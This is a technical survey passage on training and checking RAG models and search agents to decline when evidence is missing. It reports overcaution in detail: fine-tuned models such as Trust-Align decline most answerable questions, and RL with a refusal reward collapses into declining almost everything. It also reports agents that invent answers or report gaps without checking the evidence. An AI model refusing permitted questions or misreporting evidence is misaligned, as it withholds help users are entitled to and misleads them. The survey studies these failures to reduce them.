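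Insufficient context counts against an answer but doesn't rule it out, so the system can still answer when the model's confidence is very high. Raising the cut-off increases selective accuracy but reduces coverage, and the team can adjust the cut-off without changing the model.

Among the answers given, the share that was correct was 2–10% higher with the added label than with confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it scored highest. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

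The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression set c to zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma's confidence already predicted most of its errors, so the label could add little. The method needs a model that is right reasonably often, because it can only choose among the answers the model produces.

The method also needs changing for a system that must answer only from a private staff handbook. The regression is trained to predict whether an answer is correct, so it will let through unsupported answers if the model could answer the training questions from memory. The system should decline whenever the context is labeled "insufficient" and use the confidence score only to catch cases where the model misreads a sufficient context.

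### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it processes. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a pattern in these numbers that appears when a passage doesn't answer the question. They used two fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and four datasets of questions paired with passages.

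1. At one layer, just before the model starts its reply, average the activations over many unanswerable examples and over many answerable ones. Subtract the second average from the first:

   v = mean(unanswerable) − mean(answerable)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. Repeat this for every layer and for several positions in the text.
2. Test each direction by steering. Add v to the model's activations on a separate set of examples, and measure how much more likely the model is to begin its reply with "unanswerable". Keep the direction with the largest effect.
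3. For a new question with activations h, compute the score h · v ÷ |v|, which measures how far h points along v. Classify the question as unanswerable if the score exceeds a cut-off.

On the dataset used to derive the direction, the average F1 for the two classes was 84% with Llama and 82% with Gemma. A conventional classifier trained on the activations did slightly better, at 87% and 88%, but it often failed on new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

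Steering with the direction also changed how often the models refused. Adding it at full strength made them decline 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of the answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. So the direction is useful for detecting gaps, but steering with it mainly makes a model more or less cautious. The steering result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Lavi and colleagues had selected the direction for its ability to produce refusals.

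A detector may be picking up how unanswerable questions are phrased rather than whether they can be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on SelfAware, a set of questions that includes many philosophical ones with no settled answer. It scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one (0.5 is guessing). Activation-based detectors scored 0.97–0.99, but a classifier that used only the words of the question, and no language model, scored 0.87.

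CREPE is a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on false assumptions. Wording alone was a much weaker predictor there (0.59), while directions found by Lavi and colleagues' subtraction scored 0.74–0.78. The activations therefore contain information beyond the wording, but a score near 1 on SelfAware greatly overstates how much.

Neither of those datasets supplies passages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to RAG, using MuSiQue questions that each appear once with a sufficient context and once with an insufficient one. The question's wording is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the context is sufficient, and a word-based classifier scored 0.48. Detectors trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored 0.77–0.90 across six models.

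**The cut-off.** Kamiński and colleagues also used detectors to decide when four models should decline. They trained each detector on different kinds of question from those it had to judge. The models then responded correctly, by answering or declining, 52–61% of the time, up from 32–43% without the detector. A one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58–66%. In the two models examined more closely, the detector made the models decline nearly all the maths questions and none from SQuAD 2.0. It still usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance. When Lavi and colleagues reset the cut-off for each new dataset, their direction came within 2.6% of one derived from that dataset. A team with labelled examples from its own system can reset the cut-off in the same way.

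A detector can also make a prompt more selective. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of the questions that contained one but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. When Wagner used the instruction only on questions that the detector flagged, the model disputed fewer of the questions with false assumptions (42%) but also far fewer of the sound ones (14%).

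### Checking the answer's claims

A check after generation usually splits the response into individual claims and applies an automated version of the "according to" test to each. The system also needs to test whether the response answers the question, because a claim may be supported by the sources without answering it.

The check can take little computation. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the RINSE team) found that small entailment models judged claims at least as well as larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Most of the computation goes into writing the answer before it is checked.

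These checks are weak when evidence is missing. The RINSE researchers tried four methods that read a generated answer, including one that checks whether the passages support it. On questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised, all four scored 0.50–0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. RINSE scored 0.77. The researchers ran these methods with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. Systems built for fact-checking have the same difficulty. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

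Checks of this kind may be accurate only for the answers they rate most highly. *SURE-RAG*, which judges a proposed answer against the evidence, had an error rate of 16% when it accepted the top 30% of answers, 36% when it accepted the top 50%, and 55% when it accepted the top 70%.

**Forcing exact quotations.** Software can also control the quotations in an answer while the model writes it. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow a manual's exact text. After the model opens a bracket to quote, the software allows only words that continue a stretch of text in the retrieved passages, until the model closes the bracket.

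With this constraint, 98–100% of the quotations appeared word for word in the passages. Without it, one model's quotations from medical texts were exact only 37% of the time. The time per answer rose from about 0.8 to 4.3 seconds when the prompt held five passages. An exact quotation may still not support the answer.

### Statistical guarantees

None of these checks comes with a promise about its error rate. Conformal methods add one by using labelled examples to choose the cut-off. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the idea to single claims:

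1. Collect n questions typical of the system's use, have the system answer them, and label each claim as supported or not.
2. Score every claim. Their score is high if some passage resembles both the question and the claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are supported.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. For a target of 95%, take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
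5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off. If no claims are left, the system has in effect declined.

The method guarantees that at least 95% of the filtered answers will contain no unsupported claim. This holds even if the score is poor, but the method then removes more claims. The unsupported claim "Contractors get 16 weeks" would score high because it closely resembles the sentence about employees. If the labelled examples contain many such claims, the cut-off has to be higher than their scores, which will remove most supported claims too.

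An answer left empty also counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh's results for Llama 3.1 8B with one search per question show how much this matters.

| Target | Answers with at least one claim left | Of those, fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100% | 62% |
| 80% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 95% | 21% | 89% |

At the 95% target the guarantee held, and 96% of all filtered answers counted as fully supported. But four-fifths of those answers were empty, and about one in nine of the rest contained an unsupported claim. The test was small, with 30 labelled questions for each calibration. For 30 questions the formula selects position 30, so the one answer that needs the strictest cut-off sets it for all the others.

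The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The labels must be correct, and in this test a language model supplied them. The labelled questions and the future ones must also be exchangeable, which roughly means that they don't differ systematically. A new retriever, a revised handbook or a different group of users can break this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or when they added distracting material. They also assumed that retrieval always supplies sufficient evidence, so their results don't cover failed searches.

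Some guarantees cover sets of replies or evidence, not the rate of wrong answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one well-known method guarantees a set of replies containing at least one acceptable reply, which doesn't limit the error rate when a system gives single answers. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives guarantees for sets of supporting and refuting evidence. If each set fails with probability at most α, both succeed with probability at least 1 − 2α, or 90% for α = 5%.

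Limiting the two kinds of bad answer directly is more useful for a system that must decline. Wagner allowed a model to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner chose one cut-off for answerability and another for confidence, then counted the errors on fresh questions and calculated how high the true error rates could plausibly be. Llama 3.1 8B met both limits while keeping 12 of its 16 correct answers. With a confidence cut-off alone (conformal abstention), it kept only 5. Because these questions came without passages, only the procedure carries over to RAG, not the figures.

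The procedure needs enough unanswerable questions. One of Wagner's models answered just 1 of 28, yet its true rate could have been as high as 16%, so it missed the 15% limit. If a system answers none of n unanswerable questions, one can be 95% confident that its true rate of missed refusals is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes 59 questions with no missed refusals, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. These numbers hold only if the team fixes the cut-off before seeing the questions, and if the questions are a random sample of the unanswerable ones that users actually ask.

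## Training a model to decline

A team with access to a model's weights can train it further so that it declines by itself, instead of relying on a check outside the model to block some answers. The team can give the model example replies to imitate, show it pairs of better and worse replies, or let it try many replies and reward the good ones. Each approach can make a model decline much more often, but getting it to decline the right questions is harder.

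### Imitating example replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts and replies to produce similar replies. R-tuning, a method from 2023, uses it to train a model to indicate when it cannot answer from memory. R-tuning's training examples contain no retrieved passages, and Zhou and colleagues found that the method nearly doubled over-refusal when the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

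Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved context, separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA, using three versions of the data. One version kept all the original answers, one replaced 400 random answers with "I don't know", and one made the same replacement for 400 questions whose context their automatic rater had labelled insufficient.

| Training | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: declined | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: declined |
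| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 46.6% | 9.2% |
| Original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 43.4% | 0% |
| 400 random answers replaced | 23.0% | 1.2% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| 400 answers replaced where context was insufficient | 23.0% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 2.0% |

The model that was not fine-tuned declined more often than any of the fine-tuned ones. Joren and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning can make a model decline more often and give fewer correct answers. This holds only in comparison with the model fine-tuned on the original answers, which never declined.

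The training data probably explains much of the failure. Only 44% of the HotpotQA questions in the training pool had sufficient context, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples did not. Even the targeted version changed only 400 of these, so the other 720 or so still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. The researchers also saved each model at two stages of training and kept the one with more correct answers, which favours a model that rarely declines.

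Zhang, Fan and colleagues also saw little change in how often a model declined when they raised the share of refusals in its training data. They trained a search agent, a model that runs its own searches before answering, to imitate a stronger model. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the training examples, the agent declined 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions.

### Comparing better and worse replies

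An example to imitate shows the model only what to do. Preference training also shows it a reply to avoid. Song and colleagues built a training set of this kind, called Trust-Align, around the five errors that they count as hallucination in RAG:

- leaving out claims that the answer should contain
- answering when the documents don't support an answer
- declining when they do
- adding redundant citations
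- citing documents that don't support the statement.

They made the pairs as follows.

1. Collect about 10,000 questions from three public datasets, favouring questions that are hard to answer without documents.
2. Retrieve 100 documents for each question and pick five that cover the reference answer as well as all 100 do.
3. Mix relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways to get about 70,000 combinations. For the unanswerable cases, use documents that resemble the relevant ones but don't help answer the question.
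4. Write the preferred reply. If the question is answerable, GPT-4 joins the reference claims into an answer with citations. If not, the preferred reply is a standard refusal.
5. Take the rejected reply from a model that makes real mistakes. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets, and about 41,000 of its replies contained at least one of the five errors. They kept roughly the worst half, which gave 19,000 pairs.

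The near-miss documents in step 3 keep the model from learning to decline only when the text is off-topic, the shortcut that Abdumalikov and colleagues found. The flawed replies in step 5 included 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones. Refusing is therefore sometimes the worse reply in a pair, so the model can't succeed by declining everything.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, it compares the model's current probability of producing a reply with the probability before training:

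margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer sets. Suppose the context lacks the rule for contractors, and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves the probability of "Contractors get 16 weeks". The margin is then log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which widens the margin.

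The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. "Prompt" means an instruction to refuse when necessary, along with two examples, and FRONT is an earlier method for training models to cite better. The Trust-Score, out of 100, covers refusals, correctness and citations.

| Dataset | Answerable | Answered: prompt | Answered: FRONT | Answered: Trust-Align | Trust-Score: prompt | Trust-Score: FRONT | Trust-Score: Trust-Align |
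| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASQA | 64% | 1% | 99% | 56% | 39 | 57 | 69 |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 4% | 100% | 22% | 25 | 19 | 55 |
| ELI5 | 21% | 0% | 100% | 16% | 15 | 27 | 45 |

The prompted model declined almost every question, and the FRONT model declined almost none. The model trained with Trust-Align answered slightly fewer questions than the documents supported. When Song and colleagues left the unanswerable examples out of its training data, the model answered every ASQA question, and its Trust-Score fell from 69 to 59.

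The rejected replies may have contributed less to the decision to decline. Song and colleagues also trained models by imitation alone and compared them using grounded-refusal F1, which measures only the choice between answering and declining. On the three datasets, Llama 3 8B scored 66, 71 and 65 with imitation alone, and 65, 71 and 64 with DPO. DPO clearly improved its citations, raising the ASQA citation score from 81 to 88. Other models gained more from DPO, and preference training also improved refusal accuracy at every size of OLMo 2 in RefusalBench. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and the data.

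The trained model was too cautious on unfamiliar material. On ExpertQA, a dataset that Song and colleagues didn't train on, it scored 54.9, about the same as GPT-4's 54.7. But it answered only 16% of the questions, while the published scores imply that about 31% were answerable, so it declined at least about half of the questions it should have answered.

Trust-Align also assumes a context-only policy. A team that allows answers from memory would have to test each question without passages too, and prefer a refusal only when neither the passages nor the model's memory provides the answer.

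### Rewarding the right judgment of the evidence

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a finished reply for each prompt. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. The methods below compare each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the result depends heavily on what earns a reward. ARENA, a method for training RAG models, doesn't account for missing evidence. When Zhao and colleagues tested a released ARENA model with 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, it answered 87.8% of the answerable questions correctly but flagged none of the 204 cases with insufficient evidence.

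Zhao and colleagues' own method, *GRACE*, rewards the model for judging the evidence correctly. Each training question appears in several versions, with passages from five sources, including keyword search, embedding search and random selection. They randomly assigned half of the examples from each source to be sufficient and half to be insufficient. If the search missed the needed passage in a sufficient example, they replaced the lowest-ranked passage with it. In insufficient examples, they replaced the needed passage with a distracting one. The number of passages stayed the same, so the model couldn't use it as a clue.

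A reply either quotes evidence or reports a gap, and the program scores it in stages.

| Reply | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgment of the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly reports insufficient evidence | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus points for the quotation and the answer |

The points for quality depend on how closely the wording matches a reference. They also make the model lean towards answering. Suppose the model thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability s, and a typical answer earns q extra points. Quoting evidence earns 0.5 + s(1 + q) on average, and reporting a gap earns 0.5 + (1 − s). Answering therefore pays when

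s > 1 ÷ (2 + q)

If q is 1, the model should answer whenever it estimates a probability above one third that the retrieved sources contain the evidence. A team that wants a more cautious model could raise the reward for correctly reporting that the evidence is missing.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They also trained models to imitate replies based on the same data. The table gives the share of answerable questions each model answered correctly and the share of gaps it flagged.

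| Model and training | QASPER: correct | QASPER: gaps flagged | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: gaps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 62.8% | 63.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
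| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

For Qwen3-4B, training with rewards worked better than training by imitation on every measure. On QASPER, the model flagged many more gaps than before training, and its share of correct answers fell by only 4.6 points. On HotpotQA, it flagged more gaps and also answered more questions correctly. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, which declined far too often before training and missed more than half of the gaps afterward.

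Qwen3-4B did worse when Zhao and colleagues gave it only the needed passages in the sufficient examples and only distractors in the insufficient ones. It flagged 59.8% of the gaps on HotpotQA instead of 66.2%, and its quotations matched the reference evidence much less well.

Each training run took about 32 GPU-hours, which many teams can afford. It is harder to get a set of questions in which someone has marked the evidence for each answer. Zhao and colleagues treat a question as unanswerable whenever the search missed the marked passages, but Kochergin and Konovalov showed that other passages often contain the answer. Some of the responses counted as "missed" gaps may therefore be good answers. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

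### How a small reward for declining can take over

GRACE requires knowing in advance which contexts are sufficient. A simpler reward requires only the correct answers. It gives the model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, which is higher than the reward for declining when p > r. This is equivalent to the earlier decision rule, with r = L ÷ (1 + L), where L is the loss for a wrong answer. A reward of 0.8 for declining corresponds to a four-point penalty for a wrong answer.

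By this rule, a reward of 0.05 for declining should make a model decline only when it is less than 5% likely to be right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, which could search Wikipedia over up to 20 turns per question. After training, the model declined 99.9% of the test questions. With a reward of 0.2, it declined 92.1% and answered none of the rest correctly.

The way training scales rewards probably contributes to the collapse. At the start, the model isn't yet good at searching, but declining takes no skill. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a question, giving 14 wrong answers and two refusals. The refusals score above the group average, and because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantage is about 2.6 whether the refusal reward r is 0.05 or 0.9. The model can learn that a correct answer earns a higher reward than declining only from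 a group that contains a correct answer.

Once the model declines nearly every time, it has trouble recovering. If all 16 replies to a question are refusals, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, under standard methods, as the probability of one outcome approaches 100%, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. In one of their experiments, a small network could try to solve a maze or take an easy path to a safe square worth 0.4 points. Two common training methods led it to choose the safe square every time within a few training steps.

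How often a model learns to refuse depends heavily on how well it can answer before refusals are rewarded. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, after which it could answer about half of the test questions. Training with a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing then produced a refusal rate of 23.9%, compared with 92.1% without the imitation step.

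### A reward that depends on the question

To avoid the collapse without relying on a good start, Zhang, Fan and colleagues adjust the reward for declining to each question. Their method is called abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL). They first train an ordinary version of the model with no reward for declining, and measure its success rate p on each training question, counting anything below 5% as 5%. The base reward for declining is then

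1 − p^g

where g, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. A lower g makes declining less attractive.

| Earlier success rate (p) | Reward for declining, g = 1 | Reward for declining, g = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If a question has p = 0.3 and the model's chance of being right is still 30%, answering earns 0.3 on average. With g = 1, declining earns 0.7, so the model should decline. With g = 0.2, declining earns 1 − 0.3^0.2, or about 0.21, so the model should answer. The break-even success rate is 50% for g = 1 and about 25% for g = 0.2. By the earlier rule, 25% is the right threshold if a wrong answer does a third as much harm as a correct answer does good.

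**The batch correction.** A second adjustment keeps the overall refusal rate near a target. For each batch of questions, the target is 1 minus the average of p^g. If the model declines more often than that, the reward for declining falls:

excess = (actual rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

reward = base − excess × (base + 1)

If it declines less often, the reward rises:

shortfall = (target − actual rate) ÷ target

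reward = base + shortfall × (1 − base)

Suppose every question in a batch has p = 0.3, and g is 0.2. The base reward is 0.21 and the target is 21%. If the model declines 50% of the time, the excess is 0.36 and the reward drops to −0.23. A refusal then gets a lower reward than a wrong answer, which stops the model from drifting towards declining everything. If the model declines only 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.63. Zhang, Fan and colleagues smooth the correction over several training steps so that one unusual batch doesn't change it much.

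With g = 0.2, the method avoided the collapse even without the initial imitation. Precision, the share of given answers that were correct, rose from 0.500 to 0.591, while accuracy over all questions fell from 0.493 to 0.459. With the initial imitation, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662 and accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. The table shows the results with imitation as counts per 1,000 questions and adds scores for two penalties.

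| Reward for declining | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 552 | 12 | 436 | 116 | −756 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 488 | 239 | 273 | 215 | −331 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 426 | 441 | 133 | 293 | 27 |
| AWA-RL, g = 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 | 250 | −308 |
| AWA-RL, g = 1 | 458 | 383 | 159 | 299 | −19 |

Compared with no reward for declining, AWA-RL with g = 0.2 prevented 157 wrong answers and lost 23 correct ones, a trade-off that would be acceptable in almost any application. It also gave 41 more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues prefer g = 0.2 because it has the highest RA-F1, a measure that favours answering. A team whose application makes errors very harmful would choose differently, because the fixed reward of 0.8 did best at a penalty of 3. AWA-RL's advantage from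 a good starting point is therefore limited to applications in which errors do fairly little harm.

The reward also depends on how often the model used to get a question right, not on the harm a wrong answer would do. With g = 0.2, the model should answer a question it used to get right 10% of the time only if it is now at least 37% sure. If it used to get the question right 60% of the time, it needs to be only 10% sure. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that the method could make models decline more questions about minority cultures and less common languages, because models tend to know less about them.

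All the test questions had known answers, so the results show that the model became better at withholding answers that were likely to be wrong, but not that it would decline when the collection has no answer.

**Changing what training maximises.** Arora and colleagues keep one setting for the value of declining, c, but replace the average reward with

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

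The logarithm of a very small number is a large negative number, so the first term falls steeply as the model's success rate nears zero. This gives rare successes extra weight. Suppose c is 0.4 and a group of 16 attempts has one correct answer and 15 refusals. The fixed reward gives the correct answer 1 and each refusal 0.4, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The new formula gives the correct answer a weight of 0.625 and each refusal 0.025, a ratio of 25 to 1. The method still needs at least one correct answer in the group to learn from.

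Arora and colleagues trained a single model for five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. A RAG team could use the same method to set a different level of caution for each kind of question. But Arora and colleagues tested it only on mazes, mathematics and the game Minesweeper, so nobody knows yet whether it would help a model recognise that a passage lacks the answer.

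### How trained models do on an outside test

Developers usually test a trained model on data similar to its training data. Thakur and colleagues instead tested three released models on the *Minecraft* questions of DeclineCraft, with one search per question. Two came from Trust-Align. The third, Abstain-R1 (2026), had learned through rewards to reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing, but had trained without retrieved passages. Thakur and colleagues compared each model with the Qwen2.5 model it was trained from. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

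| Model | Unanswerable questions: declined | Answerable questions: attempted | Answerable questions: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Both Trust-Align models declined most of the answerable questions. If 5 of every 100 user questions were unanswerable, replacing Qwen2.5-3B with Trust-Align 3B would add about three correct refusals and about 51 refusals of answerable questions.

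Unlike the Trust-Align training, DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. This difference can't explain most of the refusals, because Trust-Align 3B declined 56.4% of the answerable questions, and the search missed the right passage for only 9% of them.

The models also did not decline mainly the questions they would have got wrong. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. When Trust-Align 3B attempted an answerable question, it scored 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for the untrained model. For the 7B models, accuracy on attempted questions fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.4%.

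Zhao and colleagues found the same excessive caution on questions about research papers. On QASPER, the 8B Trust-Align model flagged 97.6% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 9.7% of the answerable ones.

Abstain-R1 kept many more of its answers, but part of its improvement came from its prompt. The same strict template had already made the untrained Qwen2.5-3B decline far more often. When both models used that template, Abstain-R1 declined 12 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the untrained model and attempted 2.8 points fewer of the answerable ones.

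Thakur and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only trades one error for the other. That is true when the trained models are compared with the best untrained ones, but the small models improved more than this conclusion suggests. Trust-Align 3B attempted 43.6% of the answerable questions and declined 89.3% of the unanswerable ones. If Qwen2.5-3B had withheld replies at random until it attempted the same share of answerable questions, it would have declined only about 71% of the unanswerable ones, so the training taught Trust-Align 3B something about which questions to decline.

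Using a better model would have helped more than training a small one to decline. Gemma 4 31B, which Thakur and colleagues ran with thinking off and no special training, declined almost as many of the unanswerable questions as Trust-Align 3B and attempted more than twice as many of the answerable ones. If Gemma had also withheld replies at random until it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, as Trust-Align 3B did, it would have declined about 92% of the unanswerable ones. Gemma is about ten times the size and costs more to run, so training a small model makes most sense for a team that can't afford a larger one and has enough labelled questions from its own system to check afterwards whether the model answers unanswerable questions or declines answerable ones.

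## Search agents that must know when to stop

A search agent can search again after reading its results, so it has a third option besides answering and declining. For example, an agent might search the staff handbook for "contractor parental leave" and get only the rule for employees. The handbook may have no rule for contractors, or it may have one that calls them "freelancers". In the second case, another query could find the rule, so declining after one failed search may be too early.

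The value of another search depends on how likely the answer is to be in the collection. In an invented example, the collection answers 80% of users' questions, and each query has a 70% chance of finding an answer that is there. After n failed searches, the chance that the collection contains the answer is

0.8 × 0.3^n ÷ (0.8 × 0.3^n + 0.2)

This is 55% after one failed search, 26% after two and 10% after three. A second search is clearly worthwhile, but a fifth probably isn't.

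The calculation assumes that every query is a fresh attempt and that the agent recognises a failed search. Real agents often violate both assumptions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that web-searching agents often only reword the query after a failed search. Each search also adds on-topic passages that don't contain the answer, and the agent may mistake one for evidence. That may partly explain why models in DeclineCraft reported fewer gaps after repeated searches, as Thakur and colleagues found. Agents can also stop too soon, as GPT-6 Astra did in EarthRecord when it reported insufficient evidence without viewing an image.

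### The cost of searching too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions had no proper answer. Some asked about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rested on false assumptions ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The other half were answerable questions of similar meaning and length.

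Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell from about 54% to 48%, but most of that fall came from one very small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%.

Varying the number of searches that o4-mini could make gives a clearer sign of over-searching. The cost in the table is a weighted sum of generated tokens (weight 1), input tokens (0.25) and searches (500), divided by the number of correct replies. Overall accuracy is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

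| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled the cost and improved nothing. Over the whole range, the share of unanswerable questions that o4-mini declined fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

One reason may be that documents rarely record that a question has no known answer. A model judge classified only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions as evidence that the question had no answer. Models declined to answer 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents were of this kind, compared with 16–20% when none were. Some of that difference could arise because questions with such documents are easier to recognise as unanswerable.

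Xie, Gopinath and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question. This raised the average refusal rate of six models only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents too low. Telling the models to consider declining worked better, raising the rate to 60.2%, and giving them examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points with either prompt.

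### Multi-step questions with a defect

Many questions for search agents take several steps, and the agent may discover a problem only partway through. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions, each with two to five steps, including one that can't be completed. One question is which country will host the 2050 edition of the sports competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. The agent can work out that this is the Olympics, but nobody knows the host. Other questions contain a false assumption or leave out necessary details. The defect is in the question, so adding a document wouldn't fix it, unlike the gap in the handbook.

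The main measure is the target-aware correct halting rate:

TCHR = replies that avoid answering for the right reason ÷ all questions

A reply can do this by declining, asking for clarification or correcting a false assumption.

The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. They had no instruction to decline and ran with thinking turned off. The table shows seven of the ten models.

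| Model | TCHR without search | TCHR with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
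| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The best score was 42.9%, and search lowered the score of every model except the best one. GPT-5.4 usually invented an answer. Qwen3.6-27B invented the fewest answers of the ten models, but it usually kept searching until it reached the search limit, leaving more than half the questions without a reply. Xie, Sun and colleagues ended each run at the limit without requesting a final reply, so some of these agents might have declined properly if asked. A system with a search limit should request a final reply when the agent reaches it.

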